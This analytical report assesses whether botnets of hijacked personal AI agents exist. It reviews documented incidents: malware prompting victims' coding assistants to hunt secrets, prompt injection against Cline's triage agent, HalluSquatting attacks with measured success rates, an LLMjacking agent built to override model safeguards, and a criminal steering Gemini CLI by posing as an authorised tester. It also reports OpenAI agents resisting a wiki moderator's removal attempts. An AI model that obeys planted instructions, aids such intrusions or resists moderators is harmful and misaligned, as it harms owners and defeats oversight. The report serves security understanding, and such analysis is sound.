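Botnet operators also benefit less from agents being alike than from routers being alike, because a provider's fix to its model would reach all its customers' agents at once, except those running an open-weight model at home. Cheap devices often get no updates, and owners rarely install the ones that exist. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw behind Kimwolf's rapid growth, but the botnet's spread slowed only somewhat, and copycats kept using the same method.

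The Popa botnet ran for four years and had at least two million devices by the time the FBI seized hundreds of its domains, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). An ordinary botnet like this can last for years because few people check what their television box is sending. Ines talks to her agent every day and sees what it costs, so she has many more chances to notice something odd. But the agent writes the messages in which she would notice it, and an operator could tell it not to reveal the hijacking. No published measurement shows which effect is stronger. Controlling each agent for only a week would be enough for fraud but would make a poor rental business, because the operator would have to keep replacing the agents.

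Visibility could help defenders, though perhaps less than it seems. Internet companies that carry an attack of 30 terabits per second can't miss it, but they see only traffic and have to work out where the orders came from. A model provider would receive the orders themselves but would have to pick them out from an enormous number of harmless requests, and a planted instruction to write to a friend about a payment may look just like one from the owner.

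If agents matter only as a way in, operators who hijack them should soon install ordinary malware and stop using the agents. The malicious skills that put password-stealing programs on Mac computers fit that prediction. The Carbonato botnet fits it less well, because its operators installed an AI agent on servers they already controlled, so they apparently wanted it for more than getting in. But they chose that agent themselves, so the case doesn't show that hijacked assistants would be as useful.

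## What documented intrusions show so far

As of early December 2026, nobody had published good evidence of one operator controlling many hijacked personal agents. One security company says it has found such a botnet, but other explanations fit its evidence at least as well. In the better-documented intrusions, an agent did part of the attacker's work, but in most of them the attacker supplied the agent.

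No clear case has been documented, so a large, noisy agent botnet probably does not exist yet. OpenClaw has been popular since January, and any security company that caught thousands of hijacked assistants under common control would have good reason to announce it. A small, quiet botnet could still exist, because investigators often notice botnets by their traffic, and a few hundred assistants writing plausible emails from their owners' addresses would send very little.

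### Nx: malware that used its victims' assistants

Nx is a free tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker used a stolen key to publish malicious versions of it. Strumpflohner wrote in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, that these versions were available for four hours, and thanked outside users for raising the alarm. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, put the time at just over five hours.

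The malware used ordinary code to steal keys and passwords, which it posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. It also looked for three AI coding assistants (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and prompted any it found to search the computer for files worth stealing. Kurmi called this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft.

These assistants belonged to the victims and ran on their accounts, but each carried out one request from the attacker. This is the closest well-documented case to the hijacking of personal agents. The attacker didn't need prompt injection, though, because the malware was already running on the computer and could give the assistant a request just as the owner would.

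The assistants were of little use to the attacker. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, draws on leaked data from more than a thousand cases and reports that about half of the victims had at least one of the assistants installed. Some assistants could not do the work, for instance because the owner's account had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could read blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

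The AI part of the attack got data out in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files that leaked this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, mostly keys for AI and cloud services. Wiz reported more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole leak, so the malware's ordinary code evidently stole most of them.

The attack still did considerable damage, nearly all of which would have been possible without AI. More than 1,700 people had secrets published, and the attacker then used stolen GitHub keys to make public over 6,700 private code repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub keys still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken the first leaked material offline.

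Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* offers a few theories about why attackers use the assistants. Security programs look for known patterns of malicious code, and a request in plain language may not match any of them. The victim's computer may also trust the assistant more than an unfamiliar program. And a laboratory that tests suspicious software may have no assistant installed, so this part of the attack would never run there. These advantages would also help an operator of hijacked agents.

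The low success rate probably understates what a similar attack could achieve now, because the assistants ran models from mid-2025 and the attacker was still experimenting. Wiz found three versions of the request, one of which led to more refusals. But several of the obstacles were ordinary problems, such as missing programs and accounts without credit, that would also hinder an operator trying to use thousands of strangers' assistants.

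The Nx attack also lacked the continuing control that a botnet needs. Each run of the malware gave the assistant one search to do, and Wiz described no channel for sending further orders. Neither Nx nor Wiz identified the attacker. It is also unclear how many people ran the malware but had no data published.

### Cline: a hijacked agent at the supplier

First-hand accounts of the tampered Cline update describe a less serious incident than Krebs on Security did. That report described each unwanted copy of OpenClaw as having full system access, which sounds more like the beginning of an agent botnet.

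Cline's maintainers reported in *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) that somebody used a compromised publishing key to release a new version of Cline's command-line tool early on 17 February 2026. The program itself was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw. The maintainers withdrew the release about eight hours later. They rated the severity as low and pointed out that OpenClaw is legitimate software.

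StepSecurity put the number of downloads in those hours at roughly 4,000. The number of people affected was probably lower, because companies' automated systems also download such packages, often repeatedly. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

The new copies apparently sat idle. Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, told The Hacker News that the update did not start OpenClaw's gateway, the background program the agent needs to receive messages and act on them. Cline observed no malicious behaviour. These agents could have had the full system access that Krebs on Security described, but there is no sign that anyone used it.

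The attacker probably did hijack one agent, but it belonged to Cline, which used it to sort incoming problem reports. The agent was based on Claude, and anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report. Text planted in a report could make the agent run commands, through which an attacker could get the keys for publishing Cline's software.

Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found this flaw, published a timeline in *Clinejection*. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, tried three more times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to have Cline publishing keys that still worked. Cline said it had replaced them all. After the attack on 17 February, which used a key Cline had missed, the company admitted that it had deleted the wrong one.

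*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker had spotted Khan's test attack before Khan published it. The investigator objected strongly to the low severity rating. The rating seems fair for what the update did, but too low given that the attacker could have used the same release to deliver a password-stealing program.

The Hacker News reported that nobody knew who was behind the attack or what they wanted. The attack installed a well-known program on strangers' computers but left it switched off, which would be odd for a thief to do. It seems at least as likely to have been a joke or a demonstration as an attempt to build a botnet that failed at the first step.

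In the Cline case, prompt injection apparently let an attacker reach many computers by hijacking a single agent. That agent was valuable because it worked close to the keys for software that many people install. The household agent that Ines and Paul use isn't close to any such keys. The case therefore supports Madduluri's argument about software suppliers better than it supports the idea of gathering thousands of assistants into a botnet.

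### Attackers who bring their own agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it had detected in September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations at the same time, and got into only a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent carried out 80% to 90% of the operation.

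The agent worked for the attackers from the start, so this was not a hijacking. Anthropic could study the campaign because the attackers used its models, which supports Lee's point that a provider can watch attacks that depend on it. However, this also means the 80% to 90% estimate comes from the company whose product was involved, and outsiders have little to check it against.

Anthropic later compared this spying campaign with other misuse of its models in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which matched real attacks to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The campaign received the highest possible risk score, 100, although it used about as many techniques as attackers rated medium risk. According to Anthropic, it stood out because the attackers had an agent orchestrate the techniques. The catalogue had no entry for this kind of orchestration.

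If the campaign was dangerous because of its orchestration, a hijacked assistant would be a poor substitute for the attackers' own agent. To orchestrate an intrusion, an agent has to pursue one goal through many steps, with someone available to correct it when it goes wrong. A hijacked assistant is poorly suited to this because it also has to answer its owner's messages, and the owner can interrupt it at any time. It could more easily do short jobs that don't depend on one another.

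TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* gives a much closer view of this kind of work. It draws on more than 200 logs of sessions between Google's agent, Gemini CLI, and the criminal who told it that he was an authorised tester. The sessions took place between 19 March and 21 April 2026. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, calls him "bandcampro". It did not explain how it obtained the logs.

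His botnet consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic and gave him access to the clinic's database. The computers ran ordinary malware, and the only agent was the one he used to operate them. He wrote what he wanted in Russian, and the agent wrote the code, ran the control server and passed his orders to the infected machines. In a botnet of hijacked agents, the agents would instead be in the victims' homes.

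The six minutes in the title are the time the agent took to set up a new control server after security software began blocking the old setup. But according to TrendAI's timeline, the botnet was not working again until 2 hours and 40 minutes after the man gave the first instruction. The infected computers had not reconnected when he came back from a break. The agent later worked out that the old server was interfering, and the man had to shut it down himself.

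TrendAI calculated that the operator wrote 11% of the text in the logs and the agent wrote 89%. This split is a weak measure of who was in charge, because a person who gives short orders can still make all the important decisions. The operator chose the targets and was there to restart or redirect the agent when it failed. But the agent also made 59 suggestions he had not asked for during the move to the new server.

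The logs also record the agent's refusals and failures. The attacker once asked for a program that would spread through a network by itself, but the agent refused and he moved on to something else. On other occasions it declined a task but suggested how he could do it by hand. During an attempted break-in at a company, the agent lost track of what it was doing because the session had grown too long, and the attempt failed. A few of the passwords it guessed did let him into websites.

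He kept the knowledge needed to run the botnet in three short text files, which a new session could use to rebuild everything. TrendAI warned that criminals could easily share such files and use them with other capable agents. That would mainly help people who run their own agents. Someone who tried to use the files with Ines and Paul's assistant would first have to get it to accept the instructions and keep following them, without being able to supervise it directly and correct its mistakes.

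Two other cases fit the same pattern. In an analysis quoted by Krebs on Security, Amazon's CJ Moses wrote that the low-skilled attacker who broke into more than 600 network devices moved on whenever he met stronger defences. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who used two commercial coding agents to break into 14 companies and left large gaps in his own work. For such attackers, the agent makes up for missing skill. They can get one from a commercial service, so it is unclear why they would hijack other people's.

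### Symantec's decoy

Attackers might hijack AI models partly to avoid the bill and the provider's supervision. In the summer of 2026, Symantec caught a program built to do this. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that Symantec had put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI model. The program's operators sent the decoy their complete working instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

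The attackers had built the agent themselves but designed it to run on other people's models. It would search for models that anyone could reach over the internet and use them to plan each step of an attack, while their owners paid for the inference. The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and came with about 74 tools, including ones for finding targets, stealing databases, mining cryptocurrency and controlling a botnet.

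Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, noted that the decoy recorded all this but never ran any of the tools. The figure of 100,000 is therefore a design limit. Symantec did not observe the agent completing even a short attack and did not publish a count of successful ones. The other cases give some reason to doubt that a hijacked model could keep working for that long. Bandcampro's agent lost track during a single long session, and many assistants in the Nx attack failed at one simple search. The operators had clearly expected refusals, since they included text meant to override a commercial model's safeguards.

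The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of other addresses. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed settings. One request, sent a day after the agent's instructions arrived, contained a script for installing mining software, apparently written for camera servers. The total suggests that many people are looking for models to misuse, but it gives little indication of how many use this particular agent or whether the senders were connected.

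This is LLMjacking. As in a botnet of hijacked personal agents, the victim pays for the computing. The operator gets much less from each victim, though, because a model server left open usually has no inbox, contacts or passwords to the owner's accounts. The operators would gain computing power and some anonymity, but they would still have to break into their targets from outside.

Symantec's researchers found that none of the techniques were new. They thought the combination mattered more, because an attacker could give the model a goal and let it work, which lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign. What the clinic operator did with Gemini makes this plausible, but it remains a prediction for this agent.

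### The one claim of an OpenClaw botnet

To show that a botnet of hijacked agents exists, an investigator would have to establish that the agents' owners had not agreed to the work and that the agents' orders came from one source. It would also matter whether the agents' own models were doing the work, because otherwise the computers would be little different from those running any other malware.

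DataDome, which sells protection against automated traffic, makes the boldest claim. Its *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* says that attackers hijacked OpenClaw installations whose owners had left them open to the internet. DataDome's researchers identified OpenClaw installations by features visible in internet scans, then looked for traffic from the same machines on customers' websites. Most of what they found was scraping, the automated copying of prices and product listings, mainly from travel and retail sites. They also saw attempts to take over accounts and commit payment fraud.

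The traffic DataDome describes is probably real, but the company does not show that anyone hijacked the machines. Most were cheap rented cloud servers, and DataDome observes that OpenClaw is cheap and quick to set up there, which would suit attackers who want disposable equipment. An attacker who rents a server and installs OpenClaw would produce much the same traffic as one who takes over a stranger's installation, and the article describes no test for telling the two cases apart.

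DataDome's report gives no number of hijacked installations and does not trace the traffic to a common operator. Price scraping is a popular business, so the traffic could have come from many unrelated people. The researchers found that it closely resembled the traffic of conventional bots. Traffic planned by the agents' models might have looked less routine, though a model could also have started an ordinary scraping program. DataDome may have found one botnet, several small ones, or many people using OpenClaw to copy prices.

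About three weeks after OpenClaw first became popular, Cheek (2026) reported in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, written for the security company Flare, that attackers had begun exploiting it within 72 hours of widespread adoption. Even if several groups did break into many exposed instances to steal passwords, instances controlled by separate groups would not form a single botnet.

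MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, investigated how attackers could take over OpenClaw. In one example, clicking a malicious link was enough to give an outsider control of the computer. The attack was a demonstration by a researcher, who reported the flaw. Such work shows that a takeover is possible on a vulnerable version, but not how often criminals have done it. Zenity Labs' test on Moltbook has the same limitation.

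Some agents already join groups with their owners' apparent consent. *ClawSwarm*, a marketplace listing by imaflytok, advertised a skill that signs an OpenClaw agent up to a network where agents take tasks for cryptocurrency. The marketplace flagged the skill as suspicious, and the listing showed 450 downloads and a claim of more than 66 agents. An owner who installs such a skill has consented, if only vaguely, so this is not a hijacking. But an agent that takes tasks from strangers could end up working for a criminal without anyone breaking in.

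The largest documented groups of agents doing damage belonged to OpenAI. They attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the company's agents also made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove them. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported further incidents in September. These cases show that many agents can cause trouble together for months, but they show less about hijacking, because nobody had stolen the agents from private owners.

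### Where each case belongs

The household example showed how a botnet of hijacked agents differs from stolen model access, an attacker's own agent, and an agent that serves as a way in for ordinary malware. The cases below most often involve an attacker's own agent, and the two closest to the botnet threat don't fit neatly into any of these four categories.

| Case | Reported by | Closest kind | How it differs from a botnet of hijacked agents |
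|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Strumpflohner; Wiz | Between hijacked agents and ordinary malware | The assistants were the victims' own, but malware was there first and gave them only a search to do |
| Cline, February 2026 | GitHub Advisory Database; StepSecurity | Between a hijacked agent and a way in for unwanted software | The agent open to hijacking was the supplier's; the copies of OpenClaw sat idle |
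| Spying campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Anthropic | Attacker's own agent | The attackers ran Claude Code themselves |
| More than 600 network devices, early 2026 | Krebs on Security | Attacker's own agent | The attacker used commercial AI services |
| Dental clinic botnet, spring 2026 | TrendAI | Attacker's own agent | One agent ran a botnet of eight ordinary infected computers |
| Break-ins at 14 companies, reported June 2026 | Fadilpašić | Attacker's own agent | A beginner used two commercial coding agents |
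| Agent caught by a decoy, summer 2026 | Markovic; Poireault | Stolen model access | It was built to use other people's models, not their assistants; the decoy ran none of its tools |
| Skills that stole passwords from Macs, 2026 | Earlier press reports | Way in for ordinary malware | The malware did not need the agent once it was installed |
| Carbonato, 2026 | ThreatDown | Attacker's own agent, on hijacked servers | The operators installed an agent of their choice |
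| OpenClaw scraping traffic, 2026 | DataDome | Claimed botnet of hijacked agents | Neither the hijacking nor a common operator is established |
| Hugging Face and the German wiki, 2026 | Townsend and others | None of the four | The agents belonged to their developer, and no outside attacker directed them |

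## How many personal agents could be taken over

By late 2026 an attacker could plausibly have gathered a few thousand personal agents, but there is no good evidence that hundreds of thousands already form botnets. Most published numbers are for exposed instances, and many people who repeat them mistake these for hijacked agents. Anyone on the internet can reach an exposed instance. A vulnerable one has a flaw or a careless setting that would let an attacker in, and a compromised one already has an attacker inside. An agent can also be vulnerable without being exposed, because an attack can arrive in a web page or a skill.

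### Counts of exposed agents

On 31 January 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found 21,639 exposed instances of OpenClaw, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. It found them by searching for web pages with the title of the agent's control panel, according to its *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Visitors still needed a token, a secret string that works like a password, to use most of these panels.

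In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz reported a higher count from the security company Bitsight, which found more than 30,000 distinct instances in daily scans between 27 January and 8 February. That total is cumulative and includes instances that appeared in one scan and were gone the next day, so fewer were online at any one time.

Owners mostly expose their agents for convenience. Someone who wants to reach the assistant from anywhere may install it on a cheap rented server and open it to the internet. Cruz found that OpenClaw at the time required a password or token but accepted one as short as a single letter. Some people were still installing versions from before the software was last renamed, which could run with no password. Attackers were looking for such installations, and Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy online and received the first probes within minutes.

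Later counts went much higher. SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, found more than 135,000 exposed instances in February, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Claw Times reported that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks got "almost half a million" from a live Censys search during an interview in March. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070 for 31 March.

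Different search terms may explain much of the gap between the counts made from Censys data in the same month. CyberDesserts published its search terms, which covered only machines that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw and had scanned since the previous day. A looser search could include old records and other programs, so the stricter figure seems the better estimate of how many instances were online.

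CyberDesserts interpreted the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 as a sign that owners had responded to the warnings. Some probably had, but the two figures come from different companies, whose methods are similar but not identical. An agent also drops out of the count when its owner closes it off from the internet, even though it keeps running with the same permissions and skills.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Number | What it covers |
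|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control panels identified by page title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances, added up over daily scans |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Exposed instances at the reported peak |
| March | Maor, in Claw Times | Almost 500,000 | Results of a live search during an interview |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances identified as OpenClaw and recently scanned |

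Few of these machines are household computers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the company Hunt.io, found that 98.6% of the instances it examined were on cloud or hosting servers. About half of the instances in the March count were on servers belonging to the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Ines and Paul's computer in the hallway would not appear in the counts unless they had opened it to the internet. The scans therefore miss most agents that people run at home, and they probably include many servers that people rented briefly to try OpenClaw.

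### From exposed to vulnerable

OpenClaw's developers fixed three serious flaws in one release on 29 January, Techzine reported. One let an attacker take full control of an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that the attack worked even if the agent accepted connections only from its own machine, because older versions could send their access token to an outside address without asking for confirmation. The flaw therefore also endangered agents that no scan would have found.

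OpenClaw has no system for updating every installation at once, so a fix protects only the owners who install it. SecurityScorecard found that 78% of exposed instances still ran versions with one of OpenClaw's two earlier names, according to HEAL Security.

An old version suggests that an instance is vulnerable but doesn't prove it. Hive Security describes a mid-February scan in which an independent researcher found 42,665 exposed instances and verified that 5,194 of them, about one in eight, were vulnerable. Hunt.io had judged 17,500 instances vulnerable at the start of the month. *ASTELD* (2026), an August paper, repeats figures of more than 15,000 exploitable instances among about 500,000 facing the internet. These estimates use different standards of proof, but all are in the thousands or low tens of thousands, far below the largest counts of exposed instances.

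New flaws keep appearing, and *ASTELD* notes that security trackers recorded nine in four days in March. *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?* (guofei, 2026) describes how researchers at Texas A&M University sorted 470 published security advisories about OpenClaw. The large number of advisories partly reflects how many people are examining the program. The post warns that criminals could use compromised agents in botnets but reports no case of it. To take over thousands of agents, an attacker needs a flaw that works with little help from each owner and affects a version many people still run.

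### The claim of 300,000 hijacked agents

The largest claim appears in the *OpenClaw Insight Digest*, a page of aggregated news last updated on 9 March 2026. According to the Digest, more than 300,000 hijacked OpenClaw agents formed botnets that stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and flooded websites with traffic. It cites no source for the number.

The number probably comes from a scan that counted open ports, not hijacked agents. In February Cheek wrote that over 312,000 instances had OpenClaw's default port open, based on a search of Shodan, which indexes devices connected to the internet. A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections, and other programs can use the same number. An open port therefore doesn't show that a machine runs OpenClaw, or that anyone has broken into it. In the same article, Cheek gave a figure of more than 30,000 exposed instances,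 about a tenth as many.

Other sites then reported exposed installations as compromised. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw exploits spark a major security alert* summarised the same research as finding "more than 30,000 compromised OpenClaw installations". AI Productivity's *OpenClaw* later said attackers were "actively" controlling more than 30,000. The Digest could have made the same mistake with the larger number, although no document shows that it did.

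The Digest contains other errors. It treats the deletion of Summer Yue's emails as evidence of what attackers can do, though her own agent deleted them and no attacker was involved. It also describes one flaw as unrepaired more than six months after its discovery, which would put the discovery before OpenClaw's release in November 2025.

Cheek reported crimes including the theft of model keys, the interception of messages and the spread of password-stealing programs, but didn't say how many victims there were. DataDome claims to have found an OpenClaw botnet but didn't give its size. So the number of compromised agents is unknown, and the published figures for exposed agents can't be used to estimate it.

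There is similar confusion about exposed models, which are not the same as personal agents. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline about a malicious agent looking for exposed models, but its summary describes the agent as "recruiting other agents".

### Malicious skills

An attacker who publishes a skill does not need to find exposed machines, because owners install it themselves. In an early audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's main marketplace for skills, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills and judged 341 malicious, or about 12%. By 16 February Koi had found 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen to about 8%. Unit 42 reports that another security company, Bitdefender, judged about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks to be malicious.

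At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub without a code review, Cheek reported. ClawHub has since introduced automated security checks, and it had more than 56,000 skills by the spring, so the early percentages are out of date. But Fadilpašić was still reporting malicious skills in late June.

Koi counted listings, which are a poor guide to how many people installed the skills. Of the first 341 malicious skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign that published near-copies under many names. One criminal can add hundreds of listings this way without reaching any new victims. Most of the skills also worked only if the owner followed instructions to install something else, which some owners would not have done.

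Nearly all of the malicious skills were built to steal, and the main campaign took passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and similar data. Koi found two skills with a hidden backdoor that gave the attacker lasting control of the computer. That is closer to what a botnet operator wants, but these two skills still worked as ordinary malware.

Still, the skills show that criminals can reach the owners of personal agents. Whoever ran the main campaign could have delivered a program for remote control instead of one for stealing passwords, but presumably made more money from stolen wallets.

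### When an agent fetches the wrong thing

In a July 2026 headline, Cawley warned that attackers could use popular AI tools to create "new massive botnets". *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, the paper behind the headline, examines a weakness in how agents find things online. It was written by Aya Spira and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit.

Suppose Paul asks the couple's agent to install a popular recipe skill. The agent has to supply the skill's exact name in the marketplace, and sometimes it invents a plausible but wrong one. If a stranger has registered the invented name, the agent installs the stranger's skill. Spira and colleagues call this HalluSquatting, a blend of "hallucination" (a model's false answer) and "squatting" (registering names in the hope that others will arrive by mistake).

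This makes recruitment much easier for an attacker, who doesn't need to know that Paul exists or have a way to message his agent, because the agent makes the first contact. Because models tend to make the same mistakes, one registered name could catch requests from many owners' agents. In the tests, 38 of 40 requests for a popular skill, across four models, went to the same wrong name.

The researchers first asked six models for the locations of ten recent software projects, and the models were wrong 92% of the time. For five older projects, they were wrong less than 1% of the time, probably because they had learned those locations in training. Many wrong answers pointed to existing accounts or obvious placeholders, so only 27% of the answers for recent projects gave a location that an attacker could have registered. The share was higher when OpenClaw was tested on 14 skills. It chose a name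 that an attacker could have registered in 127 of 140 tries.

They then tested the whole attack on six coding tools and three personal assistants. An attempt succeeded if the agent fetched the researchers' material and then took the action the material was designed to trigger. Depending on the setting, that action was running a program or misusing a tool the agent already had.

| Application | Type | Tries per setting | Success from start to finish |
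|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Coding tool | 20 | 20% and 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Coding tool | 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Coding tool | 20 | 20% and 35% |
| Copilot Chat | Coding tool | 20 | 35% |
| Cline | Coding tool | 20 | 45% |
| Windsurf | Coding tool | 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw | Assistant | 10 | 40% to 100%, depending on model and goal |
| ZeroClaw | Assistant | 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Assistant | 10 | 100% |

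The samples are small because the researchers ran each assistant test by hand. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and four in ten with anything from 12% to 74%. The low result for OpenClaw came from the one model that fully inspected the skill's programs first, and it sometimes refused to run them.

The percentages also apply only after an owner has made a request that exposes the agent to the attack. All the coding tools received the same request, for one project. Most owners install nothing on a given day, so the 100% in the table does not mean that an attacker could hijack every ZeroClaw user.

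The attack may also have a limited reach because many owners evidently do get the genuine skill. The popular skill whose name the agents kept getting wrong already had about 212,000 installations. Perhaps owners install it in another way, or an agent that finds nothing under the wrong name tries again. An attacker who registered the wrong name would prevent those retries, but would not affect owners who don't rely on the agent's guess.

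For ethical reasons, the researchers published only harmless copies under the wrong names to see whether agents would fetch them, and tested the harmful versions on their own machines. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the marketplaces' malware checks would stop the attack. Spira and colleagues argue that such checks are easy to evade, citing the 824 malicious skills that Koi found, but that count is from February and the checks have changed since.

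Spira and colleagues did not build a botnet. The bot they had in mind was an ordinary remote-control program that the agent would install and the attacker would then use directly. Their study is good evidence that agents could help an operator recruit computers, but much weaker evidence that an operator could keep thousands of assistants at work through the assistants' own models.

### Whose problem it is

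Between February and May 2026, Spira and colleagues received replies from most of the companies and projects they had warned, but few accepted the problem as theirs. GitHub said that creating repositories (project folders) under available names is expected behaviour and that the risk came from the agents. Cursor said its bug bounty programme excluded such attacks. Anthropic pointed out that the tested applications belonged to other companies, and OpenClaw closed the report because its security policy treats any skill the owner installs as trusted.

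Each answer is defensible, but together they leave a gap. OpenClaw's policy assumes that the owner chose the skill, but in these tests the owner chose one skill and the agent installed another. NanoClaw had a better defence because it runs each agent in a sealed-off container, so an attacker who took over an agent would not reach the rest of the computer. But anything the owner had given that agent, such as access to an email account, would still be at risk.

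Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. ClawHub agreed that invented names were a risk and was considering reserving the most likely ones so that nobody could register them.

Spira and colleagues proposed much the same, as well as a simpler fix, which is to make the agent search for the correct name before it downloads anything. In one set of tests with a coding tool, agents found the right project 93% of the time when they searched first and less than 1% of the time when they didn't. The agents decided when to search, so making them always search might work somewhat less well. But the difference is so large that the fix would probably prevent most of these mistakes in coding tools, and it needs no advance in AI.

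### What recruitment at botnet scale would take

The size of a botnet depends on how quickly its operator takes over new agents and how long the operator keeps each one. If both stay steady, the number under control at any time equals the number of new agents per day multiplied by the average number of days the operator keeps one. An operator who keeps each agent for an average of one week would need about 1,400 new ones every day to maintain a botnet of 10,000.

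No published test of personal agents has come near that pace. Zenity Labs got about 1,000 agent endpoints to respond on Moltbook in just under a week, or roughly 150 a day. At that rate, an operator who kept each agent for a week would have about 1,000 at a time. If the operator used them to install ordinary malware that lasted a hundred days, the total would be about 15,000. The operator would therefore have a strong incentive to stop depending on the agents, as Spira and colleagues envisaged. Both estimates are on the high side, because agents in the Moltbook test only had to send a harmless signal.

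A tampered update to a popular program could take over agents faster. The tampered version of Cline had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Mirai spread faster still, infecting about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, because each infected device scanned for others to infect. An earlier laboratory study showed that planted text could spread from one email assistant to another in a similar way. If such text spread among real agents, the estimates above would be far too low.

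A botnet operator could reach users of OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw with one malicious skill, because all three can install skills from ClawHub. It also helps the operator that the owners of these agents rely on models from a few companies, and those models tend to make similar mistakes. The number of potential victims is large but unknown. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May, but a star is only a bookmark, and many people who star a program never install it.

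The risk varies widely between setups. HalluSquatting found that, with one coding tool, Claude Opus 4.5 never fetched the wrong project because it checked its guesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 71.5% of the time. Some of the coding tools also needed another request from the user before the attack could continue. That gives an attentive owner a chance to notice, though not everyone reads what they approve. OpenClaw offers less protection because its default single-user setup runs commands without asking.

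Models have become better at resisting planted text since these tests, which used models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer Claude models resisted every attack in two evaluations, one of web browsing and one of coding. This resistance makes it much harder to recruit agents through web pages and emails where owners use the newest models. It protects less against malicious skills, because a model can ignore every planted instruction and still install a malicious skill, whose programs then run like any other software.

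Older models and less secure variants of OpenClaw remain easier targets. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks on one variant, QClaw, succeeded. Attempts to collect credentials worked 86% of the time, but attempts to hide the attacker's traces worked only 36% of the time. A thief could tolerate this, but it would be a serious problem for a botnet operator, who would have to replace every agent that was detected.

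This evidence suggests that a competent criminal could hijack a few thousand agents at a time. Hijacking tens of thousands would probably require ordinary malware, a compromised update or a flaw in a version that many people still run. Either number would be far smaller than Kimwolf's million or more devices, but could be plenty for fraud.

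## Whether hijacking is cheaper than building or buying

Computing power alone is probably a poor reason to hijack personal agents. An attacker can instead get a model to run agents by stealing access to someone's model account, paying for an account (directly or through a cut-price reseller), or running an open-weight model on rented or stolen hardware. One stolen company account has given thieves more inference in a day than several thousand household subscriptions probably would. But a hijacked agent also gives the attacker access to accounts that are already signed in, and to friends and colleagues who trust messages from its owner.

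### Stolen model access

The best evidence on theft comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google's threat analysts and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published on 2 November. Mandiant had investigated cases at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the main figures: fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and totalled up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the thieves' access.

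These losses are not typical, because they come from large cases that Google chose to publish. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, noted that Google gave no number of incidents or victims and no overall total. The figures do show how much one theft can yield and how quickly. Business Standard (2026) reported that a May case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike involved nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

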